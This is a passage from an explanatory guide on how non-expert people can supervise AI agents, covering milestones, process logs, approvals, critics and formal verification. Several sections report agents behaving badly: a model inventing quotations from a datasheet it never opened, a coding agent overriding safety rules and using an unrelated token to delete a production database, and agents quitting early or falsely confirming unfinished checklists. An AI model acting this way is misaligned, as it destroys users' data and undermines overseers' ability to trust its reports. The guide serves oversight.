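| 4. Working spreadsheet | The manager adds an invented order that needs 200 hours, then deletes it | The forecast rises by about 200 hours in the right week, then returns to the old figure | The agent repairs the spreadsheet but keeps the forecast |
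| 5. Four-week trial | Forecasts beside the actual hours, while the manager books workers in the usual way | The average miss stays under 80 hours | The firm has not relied on the forecast |

The riskiest assumption is that past hours and orders predict future ones well enough. Milestone 2 tests this before the agent builds a polished spreadsheet. The 80-hour limit comes from the manager's own work. An error of that size amounts to two temporary workers, which the manager can cope with.

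If the rough forecast is off by 110 hours, the manager can look at the week with the largest error and may remember that the warehouse closed for stocktaking. The agent can then allow for stocktaking, but it has now seen that quarter, so a better score on it would be weak evidence that the forecast has improved. The manager held back a second quarter to test the revised forecast on data the agent has not seen.

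### The arithmetic of errors over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting all the steps right in a ten-step job. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of calculation as a baseline because it shows how far success can fall on a long job even if the later steps are no harder than the earlier ones.

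If a check after every step catches 80% of the errors and the agent corrects them, 1% of steps stay wrong (5% × 20%). The chance that all ten steps are right rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A catch rate of 80% is ambitious for a person working alone. In the experiment with planted errors, programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects, and at that rate the chance would be about 73%.

A single inspection at the end would also give 90% if it had the same 80% chance of catching each error, but its chance is probably lower, which is why milestones are useful. Most of the failed software and command-line runs that Rahman and colleagues studied ended on a step that looked correct, so the original mistake would have been harder to find by then. It would also have taken more work to repair, since the agent had built on it.

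The figures assume that errors are independent and that every repair is correct, but neither assumption is quite true. *ChainSWE* (2026) gave agents several bugs to fix in the same program. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, the agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Accuracy fell for all 21 combinations of model and set-up. An uncaught error therefore tends to lead to others, so the early milestones deserve the most careful checks.

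Several checks can also fail for the same reason. If the manager believes the agency's temporary workers supply 40 hours a week but they supply only 35, the error will pass all five milestones, and the firm will book too few people.

Repairs and additions can break work that has already passed. The agents in SWE-Milestone scored above 80% on separate tasks, but the best scored only 38% when each task built on the agent's previous work. They kept adding new features successfully while damage to the old ones accumulated. Those models date from early 2026 or before, but the problem persists. In Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, where agents extend their own programs in stages, GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests at 69% of stages, all of a stage's own tests at 32%, and both those and the tests from every earlier stage at only 16%. A supervisor should therefore repeat the earlier checks at each milestone.

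### When dividing the work fails

Some jobs are easier to divide than others. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent name changes with moving a system to a new database design, where the storage, the programs that use it and the screens people see all have to change together. The name changes are the larger job but are easier to divide, because one wrong name doesn't affect the other 99.

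In tightly connected work, every part can pass its check while the whole is wrong. In the staffing example, the agent might list each order under the date the customer placed it. The total matches the sales records, so the list passes. The forecasting program then treats that date as the delivery date. Its calculations are also correct, but the manager books temporary workers weeks too early. Milestone 2 would probably expose the error because it runs all the parts together on real weeks, which is why a rough version of the whole job is a good early milestone.

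It also helps to write down what each part requires of its input and what it passes on, such as "all dates are delivery dates". The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a formal version in which each part guarantees certain results if its input meets certain conditions. Combining these guarantees is still an open problem when an agent invents the parts as it works.

Dividing the work also assumes that how the agent reaches a milestone doesn't matter much afterward. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) states this assumption and gives a case where it is reasonable. Once an agent has picked up an object, its next step does not depend on how it found the object. In software, the assumption often fails because of technical debt.

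Finally, a milestone is of little use if the supervisor cannot judge it. The agent might offer a chart of statistical diagnostics as evidence that its forecasting model is sound, and the manager could approve it without knowing what a bad chart looks like. In the ten-step calculation, checks that catch no errors leave the chance of a correct result at 60%, however many there are. It would be better to replace this milestone with a result the manager understands, such as the model's accuracy on the hidden quarters, or to pay a statistician to judge that stage.

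## Limits on how the agent works: records, approvals and permissions

A milestone tests what the agent has produced. A supervisor may also want to control how the agent produces it, because an agent can reach a right answer by a method that will fail next time. Suppose the payroll program's tax rates came from the model's training data and happen to be correct. This month's payslips will pass every check, but the program will calculate the wrong tax as soon as the rates change.

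### Right answers from a document the agent never opened

Engineers at the chipmaker Infineon tested models for an internal service that extracts figures from datasheets, the documents in which manufacturers state what an electronic component can do. One model gave correct values with supporting quotations, but it had never opened the datasheet and had made up the quotations (Ye and Lin, 2026, *Fidelity Is Not Enough*).

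The cause was a setting meant to guarantee a properly formatted answer. On the servers that ran this model, the setting forced all output into the answer format from the first word, so the model could not request a tool and answered without one, presumably from memory. The answer passed a comparison with the datasheet, and the engineers discovered the problem only because someone read the log of the agent's tool calls.

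Ye and Lin then wrote two automatic rules that check only which tools the agent used. One flags a run if the agent never navigated the datasheet. The other flags a run if the agent navigated the datasheet but never searched the text or extracted a table, which it would need to do to double-check a value. The rules flagged none of 207 ordinary correct extractions and all 50 runs in which the researchers had withheld the tools. Ye and Lin acknowledge that the rules were bound to flag those 50, since they check for use of the same tools that were withheld.

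The rules cannot detect whether the agent read the right source. In 100 further runs, the tools worked normally but returned either nothing or pages from a different datasheet. The agents answered in only 8 of these runs, but all 8 answers were wrong, and 6 accurately reported what the wrong datasheet said. In one, Claude copied a line about a motor driver when asked for the operating temperature of a light sensor. Searching the correct datasheet for the agent's quotation worked better, since none of the 11 quotations from runs with the wrong datasheet appeared there. But this search would also reject a correct answer if the agent had paraphrased its source.

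An office manager can use both kinds of check without reading code. If the harness's log of opened files doesn't include this year's tax tables, the agent got the rates from somewhere else. If the log does include them, the manager can ask the agent for the line it relied on and look for it in the official document.

In 2022, before today's agents, the research organization Ought proposed supervising AI systems by their process instead of their outcomes. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had not seen similar telescopes succeed, but they expected this one to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought thought that supervising the process would let people use AI for questions whose answers take decades to arrive, and that it would leave a system no measure of success to game. The proposal was mainly about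 how to build and train AI systems. A later version is called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), according to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*.

Ought also recognized that a system tuned directly for a result will almost always score better on that result, which pressures developers to abandon process-based methods. These methods require the supervisor to know the right steps, as in Ouchi's tin-can factory. The office manager knows that the agent must open the tax tables, but not how it should structure the program.

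### Rule files, progress logs and saved versions

A supervisor with little technical knowledge can set some limits on how an agent works. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes several that kept an agent working for days on cosmology software outside the author's field.

A *rule file* is a text document that the harness keeps in the model's context throughout the work. It contains the aim, the main design decisions and standing rules, such as never saving code that fails a test it used to pass. The supervisor then doesn't have to repeat every rule in each new session. The payroll project's file might begin with "overtime counts by the week".

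The agent can still ignore the file, because the text influences the model but does not block any action. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* said an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes "on a tangent". The agent can also edit the file. Mishra-Sharma encourages this because it lets the agent record what it learns, but the supervisor should therefore reread the file occasionally. The harness should enforce the most important rules. Another developer in the oversight study kept a list of things the agent must never delete.

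Rules can also stay in place after they are no longer needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early when it neared the limit on how much text it could handle, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness clear the model's history. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that fixes like this are based on assumptions about a model's weaknesses, and that these assumptions can become outdated as models improve.

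A *progress log* records what the agent has finished, how accurate the results were at each stage, and which approaches failed and why. In the cosmology project, the agent might note that a method for solving equations did not suit the problem, and name the method it used instead. Without such entries, the agent tries the same failed approaches again in later sessions. But because the agent writes the log, its errors can carry over too. If it wrongly concludes that March's timesheets are unusable, it may leave them out in later sessions without checking them. The supervisor should therefore ask for evidence beside each important conclusion, such as the name of the damaged file.

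The agent should also save a new version between milestones, after each meaningful unit of work that passes its tests. This protects the work even if the computer's allotted time runs out. Mishra-Sharma learned a surprising amount of the physics by following these saved changes on a phone and looking up unfamiliar terms. This may make up for some of the understanding people lose when an agent does the work.

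A saved version may still be wrong if the tests it passed were weak. For a while, for example, the cosmology agent tested its code with only one set of inputs. Restoring a version brings back files, but it cannot undo a sent email or a bank transfer. The copies also must be stored where the agent cannot delete them.

### Sending the agent back when it says it has finished

Agents sometimes find an excuse to stop before they have finished a long task. Mishra-Sharma calls this "agentic laziness" and gives the example of an agent suggesting that it was getting late. One remedy is the *Ralph loop*:

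1. The supervisor states when the job counts as finished and chooses a code word, such as "DONE".
2. The agent works until it tries to stop.
3. If it has not given the code word, the harness sends it back to work.
4. The loop ends when the agent gives the word or reaches a set number of rounds, which was 20 in Mishra-Sharma's example.

The loop prevents an agent from stopping merely because it has reached a convenient point. But an agent can give the code word without finishing the work, and Greenblatt found that agents sometimes confirmed a checklist without completing it. The loop is also badly suited to an impossible task, because the agent can leave early only by falsely claiming to have finished. *Ralph-wiggum is bad and Anthropic should fix it* criticizes the wording of Anthropic's official version, and reports that Claude Opus 4.5 called it a "weaponization of its commitment to honesty"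 but was willing to redesign the loop to allow more freedom. A supervisor can add another code word, such as "CANNOT", and require a reason with it. Where possible, the harness should also run a test itself instead of relying on the agent's word.

Whether sending the agent back is worthwhile is a separate question. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking an agent's work. The study ran seven coding models on about 30 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 bug repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Without an added check, the models solved about 55% of the command-line tasks and 71% of the repairs. The table gives the range of average changes for the designs in each group.

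| When the check happens | Command-line tasks solved (percentage points) | Bugs repaired (percentage points) | Cost compared with no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| The agent rechecks at completion | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times where the harness rejects the work |
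| A separate critic reviews the work | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

Without prompting, agents followed only 6% to 14% of their editing turns with a recognizable check before the next edit or the end of the run. A reminder after each edit is therefore a reasonable default. Agents that received reminders also wrote less text, which kept the cost down.

Rechecking the work when the agent finished was less efficient. Asking the agent to inspect its changes improved results by less than a point on average. Rejecting the work outright helped more but raised the cost by half or more. Stepping in earlier, while the agent still had time to fix problems, produced the best results in this group.

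The separate critic, a cheaper model, gave the best return. It started fresh with the task and the agent's changes, and in some designs it also saw the record of the agent's work. It could run its own tests but not change anything, so it sent its findings to the agent. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for dates in a log and assumed that each date came after the computer's network address. The critic tried a line with the date first, the pattern missed it, and the agent fixed the pattern. More critics or more rounds of review raised scores on the command-line tasks by up to 3.5 points. On 18 visual tasks, such as games and data explorers, human raters also clearly preferred work that a critic had reviewed.

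An agent can also damage its work while checking it. One task involved a program that publishes web pages from saved code. Qwen3.7-Max passed this task without an instruction to verify its work but failed with one, because it deleted the code store to prepare for another test and lost the part that publishes the pages. When the harness prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck its work on the same task, the agent published test pages and left them there. An agent should run its tests on a copy.

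These averages combine very different results from individual models. One completion check raised Qwen3.7-Max's score on the command-line tasks by 10.7 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. With so few tasks, a gap of a point or two between designs is weak evidence that one is better. The evidence for a separate critic is stronger, since all four versions improved the average on both sets of tasks.

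### Separate test and live systems: the PocketOS deletion

Programmers normally test changes on a *staging* system, a copy that customers don't use, before making them on the *production* system that the business depends on. On 24 April 2026, this separation failed at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses.

*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, based on an interview with its founder, Jeremy Crane, and his post on X. Crane had given a routine task on the staging system to a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent encountered mismatched login details and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required a *token*, a password that programs use, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. The volume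 held the production database. The incident took nine seconds, and customers lost access to their reservation records.

Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, but they did not stop the agent. The staging system gave no protection either, because the token worked for everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes in the company's own write-up, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed.

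Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so customers could undo them, but the agent sent its command through the API, which deleted data immediately. Crane said the backups were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. According to Abdelwahab, the command also made the backups look unavailable, but Railway kept further copies elsewhere and eventually recovered the data. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

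Watching the agent did not help. Crane was at his computer at the time, but he only began to realize what had happened when messages arrived about failing systems. A delay or a narrower token would have worked even if no one had noticed the mistake in time.

Supervisors should therefore consider what an agent could do with every password it can reach, as well as what they have told it to do. An office manager could put copies of the timesheets on a computer with no bank login and keep a backup the agent has no password for. The operator of the healthcare platform similarly kept control over what went live. Someone without technical knowledge may need to pay an expert to check the passwords and practise restoring the data.

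A *sandbox* goes further by running the agent's tools in an isolated space where they can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that this is safe but takes upkeep, because someone has to configure each new ability the agent needs. If a sandbox keeps blocking people's work, they may be tempted to turn it off.

### Why people approve almost everything

One safeguard is to make the agent ask before it acts, as Claude Code once did by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which suggests that approving them can become a habit.

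That figure alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands that deserve approval. In a more informative test, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's figures. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

It is understandable that supervisors check approval requests less carefully over time. Reading a request takes effort, and if the last fifty were harmless, reading them prevented nothing. Clicking "approve" lets the work continue at once, whereas refusing means working out what to do instead. The click soon becomes automatic, and a dangerous request looks much like the harmless ones. A supervisor who cannot understand the command has even less reason to pause.

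People treat plans differently from individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. Another possible reason is that a plan contains more to disagree with, since two good developers might want different designs but would both let the agent list the files in a folder. Either way, a supervisor may be able to judge a plan but often can't judge a request to run an unfamiliar command.

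Anthropic has an interest in these results. It published the approval rate to explain why it was making *auto mode*, in which software decides which actions to allow, the default for most of its plans. Still, the same problem would affect any system that constantly requests approval for actions that are almost always right to take.

### Where to spend human approvals

The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. They rarely monitored agents live, and most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked. When they noticed a problem midway, their corrections didn't always work. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instruction and start again.

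This suggests spending attention on the limits and the plan, before the agent builds anything. However, the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company. Skipping live monitoring is riskier on a job that runs overnight. Review at the end is also less reliable when the supervisor lacks expertise. In unfamiliar areas, even experienced developers tended to trust the agent because they had no basis for objecting. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit".

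*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends that agents get approval before acting when the action would have serious consequences and be hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when the action would affect people other than the supervisor. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* follows a similar rule, letting auto mode handle all of their own coding but returning to manual review when the agent's work affects other teams.

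For the payroll, the manager might divide the agent's actions like this:

| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Read the timesheets or last month's payslips | No approval, but the harness logs each file |
| Change the program in the test copy | No approval, but the agent saves each version |
| Use a new version for real wages | The manager approves it after seeing the test results |
| Email payslips to employees | The manager approves the whole batch |
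| Pay wages or change someone's bank details | The manager approves it on the bank's own website |
| Delete payroll records | The agent has no permission to do this |

An approval request should show what will change. For a flight booking, Shi and DiFranzo would show the exact itinerary, final price, travellers and restrictions, because "shall I proceed?" leaves too much out. Before paying wages, the manager needs to see the number of payments, the total and any bank details that have changed since last month. This information should come from the bank's records, not the agent's summary.

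Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, but did not test whether these placements prevent harm. Forty of the documents clearly described the agent's access to tools, but only 6 clearly described where approvals were placed and only 2 a way to recover from mistakes. Developers may have controls they don't describe, and one person did most of the coding of the documents. Still, the audit suggests that a supervisor looking for published advice will find much more about what agents can do than about when to stop them.

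### What Project Vend found about procedures

Since 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs have tested procedures and approvals on an agent named Claudius, which ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because it quoted low prices and optimistic delivery times as soon as a customer asked for something.

In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the team told Claudius to look up prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting. Anthropic describes this as one of the most effective changes. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic compares the procedure to institutional memory, since a checklist can help a worker avoid a mistake that someone else made.

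The business improved, and weeks with losses largely disappeared. But the team also switched to newer models, gave Claudius better tools and changed its instructions, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the procedure. The procedure was also still an instruction, which Claudius could have disregarded. The team set a stricter limit on purchases by giving Claudius no way to pay, so a person had to be involved.

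The team also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, and Cash announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the revenue entirely. Anthropic thinks the shop may have begun to make money despite Cash's management.

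Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee stopped them by pointing out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

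## Checking results without being able to produce them

The employee only had to know one fact to stop the onion contract, and didn't need to be good at running a shop. Checking work often takes less knowledge than doing it, and a supervisor who cannot do the work has to look for checks that don't require the same expertise.

As Cook notes in *Automation and Validation*, verifying a solution often takes far less computation than finding one. Some problems have a *certificate*, evidence that lets anyone confirm the answer with little computation. Suppose the office manager asks an agent for a weekly rota that covers 1,600 hours of shifts using as few people as possible, with nobody working more than 40 hours. The agent may have to try thousands of rotas, but the manager can check the finished one by adding up the columns. If it uses forty people, the manager can also be sure that no rota could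 use fewer, because thirty-nine people could work at most 1,560 hours.

The rota is easy to check because anyone can see from the answer whether it meets the requirements. The claim "we paid no invoice twice last year" is harder to check. One duplicate would disprove it, but someone would have to repeat the whole search to confirm it. A five-year sales forecast is harder still because nobody can confirm it for five years. MIT Sloan warns that checking will often take more time as agents take on longer and riskier tasks. Schwartz took hours just to confirm the main error in his physics paper.

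Experienced programmers disagree about whether a person can check results without reading the work. The engineer who blogs as ezyang (2026) describes a project written entirely with AI, but reads every line and uses this method only for code they could have written from scratch. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* reports that one team's heavy testing with no code review produced much higher quality than any process that relied on review. Both are personal accounts. The office manager cannot use the first approach but can use the second if someone knows what to test.

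For *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026), Anthropic interviewed 129 people who had registered for its AI courses. When they described recent work with Claude, 51% mentioned checking its output against something external, such as source documents, tests, their own data, another person or a second AI. Sixty-two people named something that made checking difficult, most often a lack of expertise, though Anthropic had expected a lack of time. One learner watched gardening videos so they could judge Claude's advice.

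These users were keen and mostly experienced, so the share among people in general is probably lower. They also described their own habits to an AI interviewer, and some may have made checks they didn't mention.

External checks vary widely in strength. Formal proof is the strongest, followed by comparison with a trusted reference, tests against known answers and rules that must hold, repetition by a different method, and random spot checks. Questioning the agent is the weakest because its answers come from the same source as the work. This order is rough because a formal proof can address the wrong requirement, in which case a weak check of the right one is more useful.

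### Formal proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function connected with prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Anthropic's models wrote the proof, which is 17.4 million lines long. Reading it at 500 lines an hour, forty hours a week, would take about 17 years. By the next day, other people had confirmed that it was correct.

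They could do this because the proof is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the *kernel* accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, describes four checks.

1. **The statement is right.** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted its wording.
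2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same proof file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked on an exported copy, so that no code hidden in the original could interfere.

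Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker took only 28 minutes to check the proof and another took just over three. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, someone could add the desired conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

The communities certified the proof without anyone needing to follow the argument, and then said they looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

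A person still has to read the statement. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. Anyone who knows the zeta function can compare this with a textbook in a few minutes, but everyone else has to trust the experts who vetted it.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement is proved but not that it is the intended one. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that the statement's name doesn't establish this either, since it is easy to write some other statement and call it "TheRiemannHypothesis".

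The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example of how a theorem can be misstated. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A version stated for Lean's "natural numbers" is false, though it looks right, because those include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake is harmless because the statement is false, so nobody can prove it. A wrong statement that can be proved is more dangerous. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* lists several types, two of which are easy to illustrate with payroll. A *vacuous* statement applies to nothing. For example, a program trivially pays the right overtime to "everyone who works more than 168 hours in a week", because no week is that long. An *over-constrained* statement proves less than its author claims.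 If a proof covered only people who work the same hours every week, the faulty monthly rule would pass in any four-week month, because it gives those people the same pay as the weekly rule.

Gaps between a claim and its formal version are common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of those 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily have assumed so. Some formal statements are far too long to read in a few minutes. For a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones.

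The checking software could also be faulty. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner has not seen an agent exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. The Lean developers responded by supplying checkers with proofs of their own correctness, and two of these were among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Cook thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to be misled by faulty software.

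Cook examined collision-avoidance software for Amazon's drones and found that the formally verified version made unrealistic assumptions, such as two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. Similarly, an agent could prove that its payroll program pays time and a half on hours above 160 a month, but the employee would still be $100 short because that is the wrong rule.

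### Comparison with a trusted reference

A supervisor can check an agent's results against those of an older program that people already trust. This works for many more jobs than proof does, because few jobs come with a statement precise enough to prove. Mishra-Sharma's cosmology project relied on such a comparison.

The task was to write a *Boltzmann solver*, a program that predicts the pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. The solver starts from assumptions, such as how much of the universe is dark energy, and calculates how light, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter evolved in the early universe. Cosmologists compare the predictions with telescope data to see which assumptions fit. Their two standard solvers are CLASS and CAMB.

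Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted a solver that was also *differentiable*, meaning it could calculate how each prediction shifts when an assumption changes slightly. This makes the fitting much faster. Specialists had built such solvers with some of CLASS's features, usually over months or years. Mishra-Sharma knew the science in outline but could not have written one in a reasonable time, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the solver.

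The target was to agree with CLASS, the reference, to within 0.1% on the main outputs. Mishra-Sharma chose that figure because CLASS and CAMB typically differ by about that much. This is a good way for an outsider to set a tolerance, because it requires knowing only how closely the trusted programs agree with each other, not how a solver works. Specialists do something similar. *CLM-JAX v3.2.46* (2026), a new version of a program that simulates the land surface in climate models, measured its errors against the small numerical differences that the original program produces.

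The agent wrote tests that compared its code with CLASS and ran them as it worked. It needed to compare more than the final results, because each stage of a solver uses the previous stage's output. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), an earlier account of the project, explains that a subtle error in the stage that models the formation of the first atoms silently shifts the quantities calculated after it. A wrong final curve doesn't show where the mistake is, but an agent can compare intermediate values with those in CLASS to find the first stage at which the two programs differ.

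After a few days and several restarts, Mishra-Sharma, an outsider, had a largely working solver that agreed with CLASS to within 1% across its various outputs. Mishra-Sharma does not report that it reached 0.1%, and describes it as not production-grade because in some conditions it doesn't match CLASS closely enough. Claude also produced the chart of the solver's accuracy over time, reconstructing the figures on request.

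The most instructive problem was that, for a while, the agent tested its code at only one *parameter point*, a single set of assumptions about the universe. A program can be right at one point and wrong almost everywhere else. If a formula should contain x² but the agent writes x, tests run only at x = 1 would all pass, because the two are equal there. The reported accuracy would be true for that one set of assumptions, but cosmologists use a solver to try out many different ones.

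Mishra-Sharma could have caught this without knowing any more physics, by asking which inputs the tests covered. *ABCMB* (2026), a paper by specialists on another differentiable solver, reports accuracy comparable to that of CLASS over a wide range of parameters. Tests may also need to cover a long enough period. During the development of CLM-JAX, some differences from the original appeared only after one simulated year, because certain quantities update annually. Similarly, a payroll comparison that stops in November would miss errors in anything the program does only at the end of the tax year.

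The agent also made mistakes that a cosmologist would have seen at once. It made errors with *gauge conventions*, which are different choices of coordinates for describing the same small ripples in the early universe. Values from different gauges cannot be compared directly. The agent also spent hours looking for bugs that an expert would have spotted instantly. The comparison with CLASS could show that something was wrong, but not what. On this project the lack of expertise slowed the agent down, but in a job with no reference the same mistakes might have stayed in the finished program.

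The supervisor therefore has to know what conditions the new program will face and how large a difference matters. They also have to trust the reference, because an agent that copies its behaviour will copy its errors too.

### Known answers and rules that must hold

Without a trusted program, a supervisor may still know the right answer for a few cases, such as the office manager's invented employee. Such a case is useful only if the right rule and a plausible wrong rule would give different answers for it.

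A supervisor may also be able to check an answer against something that must be true of every correct answer. Cook calls these *consistency checks*, and gives as examples a transaction whose inputs must equal its outputs and a physical calculation that must conserve energy. In the payroll, each person's gross pay must equal their net pay plus tax and other deductions, and the hours on the payslips must add up to the hours on the timesheets. The manager can have these checked for all forty employees every month without knowing what anyone should earn.

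Cook calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, because they miss every error that doesn't break the rule being checked. The faulty overtime program accounts for all 160 hours and its deductions add up, so it passes both checks.

A better rule for this purpose describes how the answer should change when the input changes. Moving ten hours from a 50-hour week to a 30-hour week should lower the employee's pay, because both weeks then have 40 hours and no overtime. The monthly program still gives $3,200, so someone can see the error without knowing the correct figure.

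Rules like this work well with *fuzzing*, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and looks for crashes or broken rules. Luu recommends it as a default testing method, and describes a sceptic who tried it with Claude and immediately found several kinds of bug. The agent could invent 10,000 timesheets overnight and report every case in which a rule fails. But the manager should supply the rules, or at least approve them, because an agent that has misread the overtime policy will write tests based on that misreading.

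### Repetition by a different route

A second calculation is most useful when it avoids the step that might be wrong in the first. *Dark matter-baryons elastic coupling* (2026), a study of a possible interaction between dark matter and ordinary matter, includes such a check. The solver CLASS uses an approximation for the period when light and ordinary matter were tightly bound together. The physicists had to modify this approximation for the new interaction, so they checked its accuracy by repeating the calculation in SymBoltz, a newer program that solves the full equations throughout. The two programs gave compatible results, so the approximation was good enough.

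The agreement between the programs is convincing on that point because they handle it differently. It is much weaker evidence about anything they share, such as the equations for the interaction itself, which the same people put into both.

A supervisor therefore has to know, at least roughly, where the first method might have gone wrong. For the payroll, the weak point is the phrase "pay overtime at time and a half" in the manager's instruction. A second agent may misread that phrase the same way, so it would be better to give the second agent the employment contracts and never show it the instruction or the first program.

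Trying to disprove a result also takes a different route from trying to prove it. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude found a new result in number theory and had other agents test it. Some reviewed the proofs or searched for counterexamples. Others re-proved the result from scratch and searched 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it. Claude still recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined the work, and Claude and another employee produced a version in Lean.

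### Random spot checks

Some work consists of many separate items, and checking all of them would take as long as doing the job. Suppose an agent copies the due dates from 5,000 supplier invoices into a table, and the manager compares some entries with the invoices.

If 2% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 50 randomly chosen entries are all correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so a manager who checks 50 has a 64% chance of finding at least one error. Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 checks.

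This assumes that the manager recognizes every error they look at, which is reasonable for dates. But suppose the agent also sorted the invoices into tax categories, and the manager recognizes only 40% of the mistakes, close to the share of silent defects that programmers fixed in the experiment with planted errors. Each check then has a 0.8% chance of exposing an error (2% × 40%), and 50 checks have a 33% chance of exposing at least one.

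Suppose the manager checks 50 entries and finds no errors. If 6% of the entries were wrong, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so a rate that high is unlikely. In general, if *n* checks find no errors, the supervisor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate *p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

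The rule gives an upper limit only on the rate of defects that the checker would recognize. A checker who recognizes 40% of all defects has to divide that limit by 0.4, which raises it from 3/*n* to 7.5/*n*.

| Random checks | Chance of finding an error if 2% are wrong: checker recognizes all errors | Same, but checker recognizes 40% | Upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample: checker recognizes all errors | Same, but checker recognizes 40% |
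|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| 149 | 95% | 70% | 2% | 5% |
| 373 | 99.9% | 95% | 0.8% | 2% |

A checker who can't recognize any errors will find none in the sample, whether 1% of the items are wrong or all of them are. Checking more items will make this person feel better informed but will not lower the upper limit on the error rate.

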